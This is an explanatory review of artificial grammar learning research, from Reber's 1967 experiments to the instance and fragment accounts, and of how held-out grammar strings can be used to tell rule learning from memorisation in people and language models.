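# Held-out artificial-grammar strings as a test of rule learning versus memorisation in language models

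## What the test is and the terms it needs

Artificial grammar learning is an experimental method from cognitive psychology. An experimenter writes a small set of rules for stringing letters together and shows a learner some strings that follow them, without revealing the rules. The learner then sorts new strings into those that follow the rules and those that break them. The psychologist Arthur Reber gave the method its modern form in 1967, to study how people pick up complicated patterns without instruction. Researchers have since given much the same test to neural networks and language models, so "learner" here means a person or a model.

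The method tests whether a learner that handles a new case correctly has learned the rule or recognised something familiar. Ordinary language is poorly suited to this test because nobody has a full record of what a speaker has heard before. With invented strings, the experimenter has a complete list of the examples from the experiment and can check each new string against it.

### A grammar and a path through it

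A grammar here is a set of rules that determines which strings of symbols are allowed. McAndrews and Moscovitch (1985), in *Rule-based and exemplar-based classification in artificial grammar learning*, describe it as a vocabulary plus a set of transition rules. A finite-state grammar can be drawn as a diagram of states joined by labelled arrows. Each path from the entry to an exit spells an allowed string.

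One such grammar, with the letters M, R, T, V and X, turns up again and again in the literature. Vokey and Jamieson (2020), in *On the Computation of the Topological Entropy of Artificial Grammars*, write its diagram out as a list of arrows, which comes to this:

| State | Arrows leaving it | Can a string end here? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (entry) | M to 2, V to 3 | no |
| 2 | T back to 2, V to 4 | no |
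| 3 | X to 2, X to 5 | no |
| 4 | R to 3, T to 6 | yes |
| 5 | R back to 5, M to 6 | yes |
| 6 | none | yes |

The path for MTTV starts at state 1 and follows the M arrow to state 2. The T arrow there loops back to state 2, and the path follows it twice. The V arrow then leads to state 4, where the string may end, so MTTV is allowed.

The grammar's loops allow infinitely many strings, but experimenters cap the length, usually at six letters. Counting the paths gives 41 allowed strings of three to six letters, out of the 19,500 that the five letters could form. The arrows determine which strings are allowed. McAndrews and Moscovitch used the same five letters with a different diagram, which does not allow VXV, although this grammar does.

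### Exposure, then judgement

In the exposure phase, the learner sees the training strings. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, gave students a booklet of 20 strings from this grammar and ten minutes to study it. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, showed people each of the same 20 strings on a monitor six times, for five seconds each time, and told them that it was a simple memory experiment. Experimenters usually show only allowed strings at this stage and don't mention rules.

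In the judgement phase, experimenters tell participants that rules exist, but not what the rules are, and present held-out strings, which are test strings that do not occur among the training strings. Some follow the grammar and some break it. In Perruchet and Pacteau's study, students had five seconds per string to cross out the ones that felt wrong.

When half the test strings are allowed, guessing scores 50% on average, and people typically score about 65%. If the halves are unequal, the percentage correct is misleading. On a test with 24 allowed and 48 forbidden strings, someone who rejects every string scores 67%. Perruchet and Pacteau therefore also report a difference score, the percentage of forbidden strings correctly rejected minus the percentage of allowed strings wrongly rejected. Rejecting everything then scores zero, as does guessing on average. For people, 50% may be slightly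 too low a baseline. Redington and Chater (1996), in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, point to two experiments in which untrained participants scored 56% and 57%, possibly because they picked up regularities from the strings during the test.

### Three strings

Three strings from Perruchet and Pacteau's second experiment illustrate most of the difficulty with the method. The counts below show how often each adjacent pair of letters occurs in the 20 training strings.

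| Test string | Allowed? | Pairs and their training counts | Verdict from pairs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTTV | yes | MT 5, TT 5, TV 9 | accept |
| VXXV | no | VX 10, XX 0, XV 6 | reject |
| VRXV | no | VR 10, RX 10, XV 6 | accept |

Suppose a learner knows only which pairs of adjacent letters it has seen, and accepts any string made entirely of those pairs. It correctly rejects VXXV because XX never occurred, but it wrongly accepts VRXV because every pair in that string is familiar. VRXV is ungrammatical because of where the pair VR appears. An opening V leads to state 3, where the only available letter is X. R can follow V only when the V has led to state 4, as in the training string MVRXV.

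This learner accepts both strings, but VRXV looks more familiar than MTTV. Its letter pairs occurred an average of 8.7 times each in training, against 6.3 for those of MTTV. Psychologists call this kind of average chunk strength. A learner guided by how common the pairs are would prefer VRXV, which is forbidden, to MTTV, which is allowed.

### What the learner may have acquired

Redington and Chater group explanations of success by what the learner would have stored: abstract rules, whole training strings, or fragments of those strings.

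Rule induction means acquiring knowledge from examples that allows a learner to classify new strings as the grammar does, more accurately than resemblance to the examples would allow. This knowledge need not be a copy of the experimenter's diagram. Dienes and Altmann set a much weaker standard for learning, which requires only that the learner acquire some content whose classifications correlate positively with the grammar's. Knowledge of letter pairs easily meets that standard. Knowlton and Squire (1996) distinguish concrete rules, such as which letter may begin a string, from abstract rules, which do not depend on the particular letters. The changed-letter test tests for abstract rules by keeping the grammar but replacing every letter with a new one.

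A learner that stores whole instances remembers complete training strings and accepts a test string if it closely resembles one of them. This resemblance is called instance similarity, and whether the learner accepts a string depends on how similarity is measured. VRXV differs from every four-letter training string in at least two positions. But removing the first letter of the training string MVRXV gives VRXV, so a learner that tolerates a missing letter would probably accept it.

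Fragments, which psychologists also call chunks, are two or three adjacent symbols. The pair learner described above stores only fragments. Memorisation is the general term for storing particular training strings, or parts of them, and answering from what was stored.

All of these learners accept MTTV. The rule learner finds a path for it, the fragment learner has seen all its letter pairs, and the instance learner may recall MTTVT, which is one letter longer. Correctly accepting MTTV therefore doesn't show which kind of knowledge a learner has. VRXV is far more useful because a learner who knows the rules will reject it, while one who knows only the pairs will accept it.

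A learner can show rule-like behaviour without holding a rule it could write down. Dienes (1992), in *Connectionist and Memory-Array Models of Artificial Grammar Learning*, describes models that do not explicitly represent any rule. In one family, lawful behaviour emerges from the way simple units connect. In another, it emerges from comparing each test string with stored examples. Explicit deduction, by contrast, means working out the rule by deliberately testing hypotheses, in a form the learner can state. People in artificial-grammar experiments usually cannot give an adequate account of how they decided, and Dienes takes this as a sign that they did not use deduction.

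For this grammar, knowledge of fragments is also harder to distinguish from knowledge of rules than the three labels suggest. Petersson, Grenholm and Forkstam (2005), in *Artificial Grammar Learning and Neural Networks*, treat the boundary between strings as an extra symbol, #, and prove that a string is then grammatical exactly when all its three-symbol fragments are on a list of 48. VRXV fails because #VR is not on the list. Someone who had memorised all 48 fragments would classify every string correctly, so no test string for this grammar could show that they had memorised fragments rather than learned the rules.

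The test remains partly useful because training rarely supplies every allowed triple. The 20 standard training strings lack the triples MVT, XRM and XR#, each of which appears in some allowed test strings. A learner that accepted only triples it had seen would correctly reject VRXV but wrongly reject MVT and VXRM. Some other grammars cannot be reduced to short fragments at all. In a biconditional grammar, each letter in the first half of a string determines the letter at the matching position in the second half. In an eight-letter string, the first letter determines the fifth, and no run of two or three letters contains both.

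### What "held out" guarantees

Holding a string out of training guarantees only that the exact string is new. All of its letter pairs and most of its triples may have appeared in training, and it may differ from a training string by a single letter. This overlap is hard to avoid in such a small language. The training list contains 20 of the 41 allowed strings of three to six letters, and the standard test list contains all but one of the rest.

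Researchers need to check even that the test strings did not appear in training. Reber and a colleague first used the standard materials in 1978, and several laboratories reused them. In these materials, Redington and Chater mark five strings that appear on both the training and test lists, so a fifth of the 25 test strings that the grammar allows were not new to the learner.

### Language models as learners

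A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Tokens are the pieces, often words or parts of words, into which software cuts the text before the model processes it. The software may split the string MTTV into four single letters or into two longer tokens, MT and TV. If MT is one token, the model doesn't receive the same symbols as a person reading the string letter by letter. An experimenter studying letter pairs has to control for this, for instance by putting spaces between the letters.

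Multiplying the successive probabilities gives the probability of a whole string. Surprisal is minus the logarithm of that probability, in bits when the base is 2:

$$\text{surprisal}(s) = -\log_2 P(s) = -\sum_i \log_2 P(s_i \mid s_1 \dots s_{i-1})$$

An improbable string has a high surprisal. For example, a source might walk through the diagram and pick with equal chance among the options at each state, counting "stop" as an option where stopping is possible. It would produce MTTV with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3, or 1 in 48, which is a surprisal of 5.6 bits. It would never produce VRXV, so that string's surprisal is infinite.

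A model that has learned only how often each letter follows each other letter in the 20 training strings, with the start and end of a string counted as symbols, gives MTTV a surprisal of 7.97 bits and VRXV 7.91. The two are about equally likely under this model, with the forbidden string, VRXV, very slightly more likely. An experimenter can run the judgement phase by comparing surprisals, without asking the model any questions. Longer strings accumulate more surprisal whether or not they are grammatical, so experimenters usually correct for length. Petersson and colleagues scored strings this way with small neural networks and divided the logarithm of each string's probability by its length.

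Researchers commonly run the exposure phase through fine-tuning or in-context learning. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the strings, which lastingly changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged and puts the strings in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) puts both phases of the psychologists' experiment into a prompt: an announced learning round with sentences of an invented language, and later a question about whether a test sentence is correct. A model that learns in context, unlike a fine-tuned one, can still consult every training string during the test. Perruchet and Pacteau's participants could not, because the researchers collected the study booklets before the test began.

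A language model has also been trained on an enormous amount of text, which may well include the journal articles that print these lists. An experimenter who leaves a string out of the prompt therefore can't be sure that it was absent from the training data.

### Why the difference matters for evaluation

People who evaluate a model mostly want to know how it will behave on cases nobody has tried yet. Perruchet (2008) writes in *Implicit Learning* that rules are powerful because they let people adapt to new situations after meeting only some of the cases the rules can generate. Recall does not allow this, so a score earned by recall poorly predicts what a learner will do when familiar parts are missing or in the wrong places.

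On the standard test, a learner that knew only the legal letter pairs and the legal first letters would classify 49 of the 50 strings correctly. Perruchet and Pacteau note that it would miss only VRRRM, which again begins with VR. They also wrote 24 forbidden strings, including VRXV, that have legal first letters and contain only legal pairs. The same learner would accept all 24 of these, despite scoring 98% on the standard test.

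## Reber's experiments and the case for unconscious rule learning, 1967 to 1989

### Project Grammarama

Research on artificial grammar learning began with a question about how children learn their first language. Children hear a limited number of sentences, and adults seldom tell them which sentences would be wrong, yet they learn rules that they can use but not state. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that such limited evidence fits too many possible grammars, so children must be born with much of what they need. George Miller, a Harvard psychologist who wrote about formal grammars with Chomsky, wanted to see what people would do with strings from an unfamiliar grammar. The summary of Miller (1969), *The Psychology of Communication*, describes this work, Project Grammarama, as a study of how people learn the rules underlying artificial languages.

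Johnson (2006), in *Learnable Artificial Grammar Rules Are Only Learned Explicitly*, describes an experiment that Miller published in 1958. Miller took 18 strings from a small finite-state grammar with the letters N, S, X and G, and used a table of random numbers to make 18 more from the same letters. He split each kind into two lists of nine. Participants saw each of the nine strings in a list for five seconds, then wrote down as many as they could remember. They did this ten times with one list and ten times with another, and nobody mentioned rules.

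After ten trials, people who had started with a grammatical list recalled 8.9 strings on average, against 3.8 for those who had started with a random list. People who learned two grammatical lists in a row also did best on the second list. Those who learned a random list before a grammatical one did not share this advantage, so it can't be due simply to grammatical strings being easier to remember.

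The result surprised Miller because the grammatical strings were more alike than the random ones, and people usually mix up similar items in memory. His explanation was that people recoded the grammatical strings. One list contained NNSG, NNSXG, NNXSXG and NNXXSG. Someone who has noticed the common frame NNSG only has to remember how many Xs come before and after the S, which turns the four strings into 00, 01, 11 and 20.

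Miller soon gave up hope that this would explain how children learn language. His participants were adults who already knew a language, they had an hour or two to learn, and the strings had no meaning.

Arthur Reber was a graduate student at Brown University when he met Miller by chance in the early 1960s, according to Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Learning: History and Applications*. He adopted Miller's finite-state grammars, the comparison with random strings, and the memorisation task that made people attend to the strings. He then added a test on strings that participants had not memorised.

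### The 1967 experiments

Reber's grammar used the letters P, S, T, V and X. It allows VVPS, for example, but not VXVPTS, because only X or S can follow VP. It generates 34 strings of six to eight letters.

In the first of two experiments, Reber told participants they were in a memory study. One group memorised 28 of these strings in seven sets of four, writing out each set until they could reproduce it correctly. A control group did the same with random strings of the same letters. The groups did about equally well at the start. Both improved with practice, but the group with grammatical strings improved much more. Because the control group did the same task with the same letters, the extra improvement can be attributed to the structure of the strings.

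In the second experiment, participants again memorised grammatical strings. Reber told them only afterwards that the strings had followed rules, then asked them to judge which of a further set followed the same rules. They judged about 79% of these strings correctly.

Arthur Reber compared this score with guessing, not with the judgements of people who had memorised random strings. Later researchers often used untrained people as a baseline. Rolf Reber and Perruchet (2003), in *The Use of Control Groups in Artificial Grammar Learning*, found that untrained people's judgements depended on features of the strings unrelated to the grammar, while trained participants did not show these biases. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one therefore doesn't isolate what training added, because it assumes that trained people keep the same biases and only add knowledge. Controls who had studied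 randomised strings showed fewer biases than untrained ones, so Arthur Reber's random-string group was a better model for a control than many later control groups.

Later studies rarely matched 79% accuracy, and 65 to 70% is more usual. Dienes pooled two sets of data from 132 people. Both sets averaged 63%, and individual scores in one ranged from chance to 80%.

Reber also asked whether people's errors were consistent, which experimenters can check by presenting each test string twice. If someone knows the right answer for some strings and guesses the rest, two wrong answers on a guessed string are as likely as a right answer followed by a wrong one. If double errors are more common than right-then-wrong pairs, the person must be applying some false rule consistently. Reber argued that when the two rates are nearly equal, what people have learned is representative of the grammar.

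In one of Dienes's data sets, people judged each string twice. They were right both times on 48% of strings, wrong both times on 22%, right then wrong on 15%, and wrong then right on 15%. On the guessing model, they guessed on 60% of the strings, knew the answer for 33% and consistently misjudged 7%. Dienes reports that the excess of double errors was small but statistically reliable, so most but not all of what these people had learned agreed with the grammar. The calculation can't show whether the 33% came from rules or from familiar pairs of letters.

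### From new strings to unconscious rules

Reber set out his case most fully in a 1989 review. During the exposure phase, participants believed they were doing a memory task and had no reason to look for rules. They then sorted new strings at well above chance, though they couldn't say what the rules were and often thought they were guessing. Because the test strings were new, participants couldn't simply be remembering them. Reber concluded that they must have learned, without being aware of it, something about the structure behind the strings that was general enough to apply to new ones. He called this process implicit learning. In 1967 he had described it as "a rudimentary inductive process" at work in language learning and in the perception of patterns. By 1993 he was more cautious about language and presented artificial grammars mainly as a convenient way to study unconscious thought.

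Even Perruchet and Pacteau, who rejected the idea that people implicitly abstract rules, described it as widely held and strongly supported by experiments over twenty years.

The case for unconscious rule learning involves two claims, one about awareness and one about abstraction, which need different evidence. Participants' inability to state the rules is evidence only about awareness. Someone who had learned only common letter pairs would also be unable to state the rules, because they wouldn't know them. The evidence for abstraction has to come from how people perform with new strings, but a new string can be made entirely of familiar parts, as VRXV and MTTV illustrate.

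Paul Reber and colleagues point out that the claim about awareness requires proof of a universal negative, that people have no relevant awareness at all. The evidence for it also depends on what the experimenter asks. Dienes and colleagues found that the rules people gave when asked to describe their knowledge freely did not account for how well they classified strings, but the same people's judgements of isolated parts of strings did. The participants could evidently access much of what they knew when asked about parts of strings instead of rules.

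Participants may also use a mixture of implicit and explicit knowledge. Karpicke and Pisoni (2004), in a paper on immediate memory span, note that most research on implicit learning has assumed that a given task draws on only one of the two. If a participant notices one or two regularities and has a vague feeling about the rest, a single percentage correct can't separate the two kinds of knowledge.

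### Why the rules had to be complex

Nobody could learn these grammars in an afternoon. Miller regarded this as a liability, since he wanted to watch people learn a grammar and they ran out of time. In his 1989 review, Reber called it a virtue. A complex grammar was meant to defeat deliberate hypothesis testing, so that any success would have to come from another process. If a grammar is simple enough to work out consciously, participants will do so, and their success will show nothing about implicit learning. The same difficulty arises with a language model that can reason at length before it answers.

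This works only if the other process can learn the rules. Johnson objects that nobody had checked whether people could learn the usual grammars in the time available, even with forbidden strings and corrections to help. She therefore built an easy, a medium and a hard rule and tested people online, with 20 to 80 learning trials and sessions of up to 45 minutes. Under these conditions people could fully learn only very simple rules, and those who scored highly could also put the rule into words. She concludes that the standard grammars may be so complex that participants can learn only fragments.

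Her results don't settle the matter, because Reber never claimed that people learned the whole grammar. A person could learn part of a complex grammar without being able to master all of it, and that partial knowledge would be enough to score 65%. Her objection still weakens the argument from complexity. If a grammar is too hard to work out consciously, people can't have explicitly deduced all its rules, but they may have learned some of them implicitly or memorised some fragments.

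Reber's participants studied only allowed strings, which made the task harder still. In 1967, the year of Reber's first paper, E. Mark Gold published a proof that no procedure can be guaranteed to identify every finite-state language from allowed strings alone. Without seeing forbidden strings, a learner who has adopted too permissive a grammar may never meet evidence against it. The theorem doesn't contradict Reber's results, because his participants only had to beat chance, not identify the language exactly. But it does make it less likely that they succeeded by learning the whole grammar.

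### Telling people to look for rules

In 1976 Reber tested whether people learn these grammars better when they try to find the rules. Before participants began memorising, he told some of them that the strings followed rules and that finding the rules would help. These participants took longer to memorise the strings and were worse at judging new ones than participants who had not been told. They also showed signs of having learned rules that were not in the grammar, as might be expected when people deliberately search for rules that are too complicated to find.

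Reber, Kassin, Lewis and Cantor reported in 1980 that instructions to search for rules hurt performance when the strings were in a haphazard order, but helped when strings with a similar structure were grouped together. Participants saw the whole list at once, for seven minutes. In another experiment, the researchers explained the diagram of the grammar to participants, who benefited most if the explanation came before they saw the strings.

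The harm did not reappear in later work with the standard materials. Dienes notes that neither his own group nor Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984) found any difference between people told to search for rules and people told nothing about them. In the 1984 study, it also made no difference whether strings were shown one at a time or all together. Together, the results fit the idea that searching helps when people can find something true, and does little good, or some harm, when they can't. They are weaker evidence for two separate learning systems, since a single system could produce the same pattern if people sometimes spent their effort on the wrong features.

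Dienes also found that participants who had to generate random numbers while they studied the strings were later worse at classification. This counts against the view that implicit learning happens automatically. The learning required attention, even though it didn't require a search for rules.

### The anagram study

In 1989, Reber went beyond above-chance scores and gave two arguments that the knowledge was abstract. One was that people still did better than chance on changed-letter tests. The other came from an experiment he and Lewis published in 1977, in which participants solved anagrams instead of judging strings.

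The grammar for this study generates 43 strings of three to eight letters, and participants studied 15 of them. Reber and Lewis scrambled the other 28 and asked participants to put the letters into a grammatical order, over four sessions. They then counted how often each pair of adjacent letters appeared in the solutions and compared these counts with the pair's frequency in the 15 studied strings and in all 43.

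The correlation was .04 with the pairs shown and .72 with the pairs in the whole language. Reber took the low figure to mean that people were not relying on how often they had seen each pair, and the high one to mean that they had acquired knowledge that was "deep, abstract, and representative" of the underlying structure. The result is striking on its face because participants' solutions seemed to follow strings they had never seen.

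Perruchet, Gallego and Pacteau (1992), in *A Reinterpretation of Some Earlier Evidence for Abstractiveness of Implicitly Acquired Knowledge*, showed that the pattern comes from the experiment's design. Participants can only rearrange the letters in front of them. The pair TT occurs four times in the strings they studied but 19 times in the 28 strings that Reber and Lewis scrambled. The scrambled strings therefore contain many Ts, and anyone who solves them correctly will often write TT, whatever they remember from the study phase.

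The comparison is also biased towards the whole language. A pair's count in the whole language is its count in the study strings plus its count in the test strings, and the test strings contain 164 of the 242 pairs. Correct solutions therefore resemble the whole language because they make up two thirds of it. Someone who solved every anagram, even by looking up the answers, would produce correlations of .23 with the pairs shown and .95 with the whole language.

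The choice of study strings also made a high correlation harder to get, because pair frequencies varied about nine times less in the 15 study strings than in the full set. The pairs most under-represented in the study strings were TV, TT, VV and XX. These may be easy to remember anyway, because three are doubled letters and TV is a familiar abbreviation.

Perruchet and colleagues tested their explanation on 53 psychology students. One group studied the 15 strings for ten minutes. The other studied only the 78 letter pairs that make up those strings, in random order, so they could not learn any higher-level rule. Both groups then solved the 28 anagrams.

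| Source of the solutions | Correlation with pairs shown | Correlation with pairs in the whole language |
|---|---|---|
| Reber and Lewis's participants | .04 | .72 |
| A person who solves every anagram | .23 | .95 |
| Students who studied strings | .18 | .55 |
| Students who studied only pairs | .46 | .73 |

The students who had seen only pairs produced the pattern that Reber had attributed to abstract knowledge. The gap between the two correlations was not statistically significant in either group when the researchers used group averages, but it was significant in both when they calculated the correlations for each student.

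A defender of Reber could reply that these students had learned too little for a fair comparison. Those who studied strings solved only 11% of the anagrams and those who studied pairs solved 2%, compared with 1.3% expected from random arrangement. Reber and Lewis's participants solved 46% over their four sessions, and abstraction might need that much practice. But their task was easier, because they arranged letter cards and usually had one letter already in place. More practice also makes the correlations less informative. In the original study, the correlation with the whole language rose from .44 in the first session to .77 in the fourth, but any method of solving more anagrams would have moved it towards .95.

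The students who studied whole strings depended less on pair frequency than those who studied pairs, and Perruchet and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of higher-level rules could explain this. They prefer a simpler explanation, that people also remember where a pair occurs. After correction for guessing, the whole-string group produced VV most often, although SS and VP had been more frequent in the study strings. Every VV came at the end of a string, where it is easy to notice, while SS and VP were always in the middle. They also concede that their evidence only removes the anagram result as support for abstract knowledge and does not show that people rely on the pairs they have seen.

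## Two rival explanations: similar instances and familiar fragments, 1978 to 1992

Doubts about the anagram study did not undermine Reber's main result, that people who have memorised a list of strings can sort new ones at well above chance. Between 1978 and 1992 psychologists worked out two explanations that do not require people to have learned the rules. One is that people compare a new string with a whole string they remember. The other is that they check whether its parts are familiar.

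### Judging by analogy

The psychologist Lee Brooks proposed the instance explanation in 1978. As McAndrews and Moscovitch describe it, a test string reminds participants of the most similar string they have stored in memory. They accept the test string if the match is close and reject it if nothing similar comes to mind.

Judging new strings by their similarity to remembered training strings can succeed without any knowledge of the rules, because strings from the same grammar tend to look alike. High accuracy on new strings is therefore evidence against Brooks's account only if the experimenter has made sure that the allowed test strings are no more similar to the training strings than the forbidden ones are.

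Brooks could also explain why study instructions matter. In his account, people who just look at the strings remember each one only vaguely, so many new strings seem similar to something they saw. People who learn each string individually accept only close matches. Reber instead attributed such differences to how well an unconscious learning process had worked.

### Separating similarity from grammaticality

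Vokey and Brooks (1992), in *Salience of item knowledge in learning artificial grammars*, separated the two influences by varying them independently. They measured similarity by counting the letters that differ between two strings. Half the allowed test strings were close to a particular training string and half were far from it, and the same was true of the forbidden ones. McAndrews and Moscovitch used this design with a grammar of their own, and built these four test strings from the training string VXRRR:

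| | One letter different from VXRRR | Three letters different |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | VXRRM | VXTVX |
| Forbidden | VXRRX | VXTVM |

A learner who relies only on similarity will accept VXRRM and VXRRX equally often, while one who relies only on the rules will accept VXRRM and VXTVX.

Vokey and Brooks found that people were more likely to accept a string if it was close to a training string, and also if it followed the grammar. Similarity had a much larger effect. McAndrews and Moscovitch, who worked from an earlier manuscript, report that in one study similarity accounted for 12 times as much of the variance in acceptance as grammaticality did. In a balanced design, the variance explained grows with the square of the difference in acceptance rates, so a ratio of 12 means that similarity shifted acceptance about three and a half times as far as grammaticality did.

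McAndrews and Moscovitch suspected that showing participants a small number of strings many times had favoured memory for whole strings. They doubled the number of training strings to 16 and showed each one only three times. They also presented the study phase as a market survey, to stop participants memorising the strings or looking for patterns. Thirty students copied out the strings as possible names for a home computer and marked which they preferred. The students then saw pairs of new strings and had to choose the one in each pair that followed the rules.

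| | Close strings accepted | Far strings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 56.8% | 49.3% |
| Forbidden | 51.3% | 42.6% |

On average, following the grammar raised a string's acceptance rate by 6.1 percentage points, and being close to a training string raised it by 8.1. Both effects were statistically reliable and similar in size. The large advantage for similarity in the earlier study therefore seems to depend on how many strings people study and how often they see them.

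McAndrews and Moscovitch also found a result that analogy alone does not easily explain. After the classification test, they asked participants which training strings they recognised, then looked at the test strings one letter away from a recognised one. Participants accepted the allowed strings in this group much more often than they rejected them, but showed no reliable tendency to accept the forbidden ones. Someone who remembers VXRRR and judges by analogy should accept VXRRM and VXRRX equally readily. Participants also filled in missing letters correctly 42% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and did no better with strings they had studied than with new ones.

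The two researchers concluded that some people abstract rules and others use analogy. They divided their participants into two halves according to whether grammar or similarity had influenced each person more, and one half then appeared to follow the grammar and the other half similarity. This is weak evidence for two strategies, because sorting people by the difference between two noisy scores will produce contrasting groups even if everyone is doing the same thing. The half who relied more on similarity did recognise more of the training strings, but across all participants recognition did not reliably predict how much similarity affected their judgements.

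The choice of similarity measure matters too. Bailey and Pothos (1998), in *Unconfounding Similarity and Rules in Artificial Grammar Learning*, argue that someone can always devise another measure that absorbs an apparent effect of the rules. They therefore asked people how similar the items looked. They replaced the letters with geometric shapes nested inside one another, ran a standard grammar experiment with 16 participants, and had the same people rate the similarity of pairs of items. From the ratings they calculated a distance $d_{ij}$ between each test item $i$ and each training item $j$, and predicted acceptance from the sum

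$$\sum_j e^{-c\,d_{ij}}$$

where $c$ determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. Every training item contributes to this sum, though distant ones contribute very little, whereas in Brooks's account the closest match decides.

Similarity alone explained 42% of the variance in how often participants accepted each item. Adding whether the item followed the grammar raised this to 44%, which was not a reliable improvement. But when Bailey and Pothos analysed the same data in the usual way, by dividing items into high and low similarity, grammaticality had a clearly significant effect. A correlation of only .25 between the two factors could have produced this effect. A crossed design therefore reduces the overlap between similarity and grammaticality but does not necessarily remove it, and a significant effect of grammaticality may be due to the remaining differences in similarity. In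 a second experiment, which used angles between connected lines instead of shapes, grammaticality did explain something that similarity could not.

### Rules that people can point to

Reber and Brooks both assumed that people judge a string as a whole. In *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*, by Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984), 50 undergraduates studied strings from the grammar and another 15 served as controls. At test, participants underlined the part of each string they thought made it grammatical, or crossed out the part they thought made it ungrammatical.

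Dulany and colleagues treated each person's marks as a set of small rules, which they call a correlated grammar, and tested how well the rules predicted that person's judgements. The rules left no statistically significant remainder for unconscious knowledge of the grammar to explain. Each rule covers only some strings, and many give the wrong answer for some of those, but together they agree with the experimenter's grammar often enough to produce scores above chance.

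A participant who rejects a string on a vague feeling still has to cross out part of it, and may pick a plausible part afterwards. Reber and two colleagues criticised the method in 1985. In their reply, *On Consciousness in Syntactic Learning and Judgment*, Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1985) rejected the criticism, saying that they had assessed people's knowledge at the time and had not relied on recall. That answers the concern about forgetting, but the part a participant crossed out could still be a justification for the judgement rather than the reason for it.

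The marks are also ambiguous, as Perruchet and Pacteau point out. Someone who crosses out the T in MVRTR may think that T is never allowed, that it can't be the fourth letter, or that the pair RT is wrong. Perruchet and Pacteau decided to test pairs partly because Reber and Allen had reported in 1978 that much of what their participants could put into words concerned which pairs of letters were allowed.

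### How fragments build up

Emile Servan-Schreiber and John Anderson supplied a mechanism in 1990 with a computer model called competitive chunking. *Chunking Processes and Context Effects in Letter Perception* (Servan-Schreiber, 1992) describes a version of it. A chunk is a unit in long-term memory made by joining two smaller chunks, and for letter strings the smallest chunks can be single letters. To perceive a string, the model repeatedly replaces neighbouring chunks with a larger stored chunk until no more replacements are possible. It then joins two of the remaining chunks and stores the result, so the next similar string needs fewer chunks. In the grammar task, a string that ends up as fewer chunks is more familiar, and the model is more likely to accept it.

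Suppose a learner has already stored the pairs MT, TV, VX, XV and VR. It perceives MTTV as two chunks, MT and TV. It also perceives VXXV as two chunks, VX and XV, because the forbidden pair XX falls across the boundary between them. The learner can distinguish the two strings only by forming larger chunks. It can join MT and TV while studying the training string MTTVT, but no training string contains VXXV. It can also join VR and XV while studying MVRXV, so it may treat both MTTV and VRXV as single familiar units, although VRXV is forbidden.

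Servan-Schreiber and Anderson tested the idea by encouraging people to form particular chunks while studying the strings. When tested, people were more sensitive to violations that broke up their chunks than to violations that left them intact. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between familiar fragments and acceptance, because the experimenters influenced which fragments people stored. The model also reproduced Miller's 1958 finding that people become better at recalling grammatical strings.

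### Studying pairs instead of strings

In 1990 Perruchet and Pacteau asked whether people needed to see whole strings. In the first of three experiments, 59 students studied the 20 standard training strings for ten minutes, some of whom were told to look for rules. Another 30 spent the same time on a list of 51 separate letter pairs. The list had as many letters as the strings and contained each pair in about the same proportion. XV, for instance, made up 6 of the 82 pairs in the strings, so it appeared four times in the list. The students who studied the list could learn which pairs were common, but not how the grammar arranged them.

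All three groups then judged the standard test strings. Students who had studied whole strings scored 63.3% if they had not been told to look for rules and 60.2% if they had. Those who had studied pairs scored 57.2%, which was better than chance but reliably worse than the others.

Some of the forbidden strings began with a letter that cannot open a string in this grammar. People who had studied whole strings could easily reject these, but people who had studied only pairs had no way of knowing which letters could come first. When Perruchet and Pacteau left these strings out, the string group scored 59.3% and the pair group 61.0%. The difference was not significant, nor was it when they used difference scores.

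Leaving out those strings is reasonable if the question is whether people have learned anything more complicated than pairs and first letters. But the result shows only that knowledge of pairs is enough to produce the usual score, not that people who study whole strings get that score in the same way. The researchers also gave the students who had studied pairs some help by telling them before the test that half the strings contained only pairs from their list. They told the others only that the strings followed rules.

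In *The formation of structurally relevant units in artificial grammar learning*, Perruchet, Vinter, Pacteau and Gallego (2002) acknowledged a further difference, that people who study whole strings become sensitive to where fragments occur, while people who study isolated pairs cannot.

### Familiar pairs in the wrong place

Perruchet and Pacteau had little chance of detecting such knowledge with the standard test, because knowing pairs and first letters is enough to classify every string except VRRRM. Their second experiment used 72 test strings, in three sets of 24 with the same mix of lengths. One set contained allowed strings from the standard test, such as MTTV. Each string in the second set contained a pair that never occurs in the grammar, such as XX in VXXV. Each string in the third set had a legal pair in the wrong place, as in VRXV.

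The researchers compared 56 students who had studied the training strings with 61 who had studied random rearrangements of the same letters. The table shows their difference scores, where zero means chance performance.

| What participants studied | Instructions | Illegal pair (VXXV) | Legal pair in the wrong place (VRXV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical strings | No mention of rules | 21.8 | 7.3 |
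| Grammatical strings | Look for rules | 17.7 | 6.8 |
| Random strings | No mention of rules | 1.1 | −2.3 |
| Random strings | Look for rules | −1.1 | −1.8 |

Across both kinds of instruction, students who had studied grammatical strings scored 19.6 for illegal pairs and 7.0 for misplaced ones. Each score is a rejection rate minus the same error rate on allowed strings, so the students rejected strings with illegal pairs, like VXXV, about 12.6 percentage points more often than strings with misplaced pairs, like VRXV.

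If these students knew only which pairs were legal, they would have no reason to reject VRXV more often than MTTV, and their second score should be zero. It was small but reliably higher than that of the students who had studied random strings, so they had learned something beyond a list of pairs. A defender of rule learning can cite this result as support.

Most of this extra knowledge seems to have concerned how strings begin. The difference score was 14.0 when the misplaced pair came first and 5.5 when it came later. Perruchet and Pacteau warn against relying on this comparison, because the position of the misplaced pair was confounded with its letters and the length of the string. In all six test strings with a misplaced first pair, that pair is VR, so someone who had noticed only that no training string begins with VR could have produced the higher score.

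People could also get the lower score for later positions without knowing the whole grammar. Petersson and colleagues proved that every forbidden string in this grammar contains a forbidden triple if string boundaries count as symbols. A person who had picked up some triples as well as pairs would therefore reject some of the 24 strings. For example, MVXV has a legal first letter and only legal pairs, but no allowed string contains MVX.

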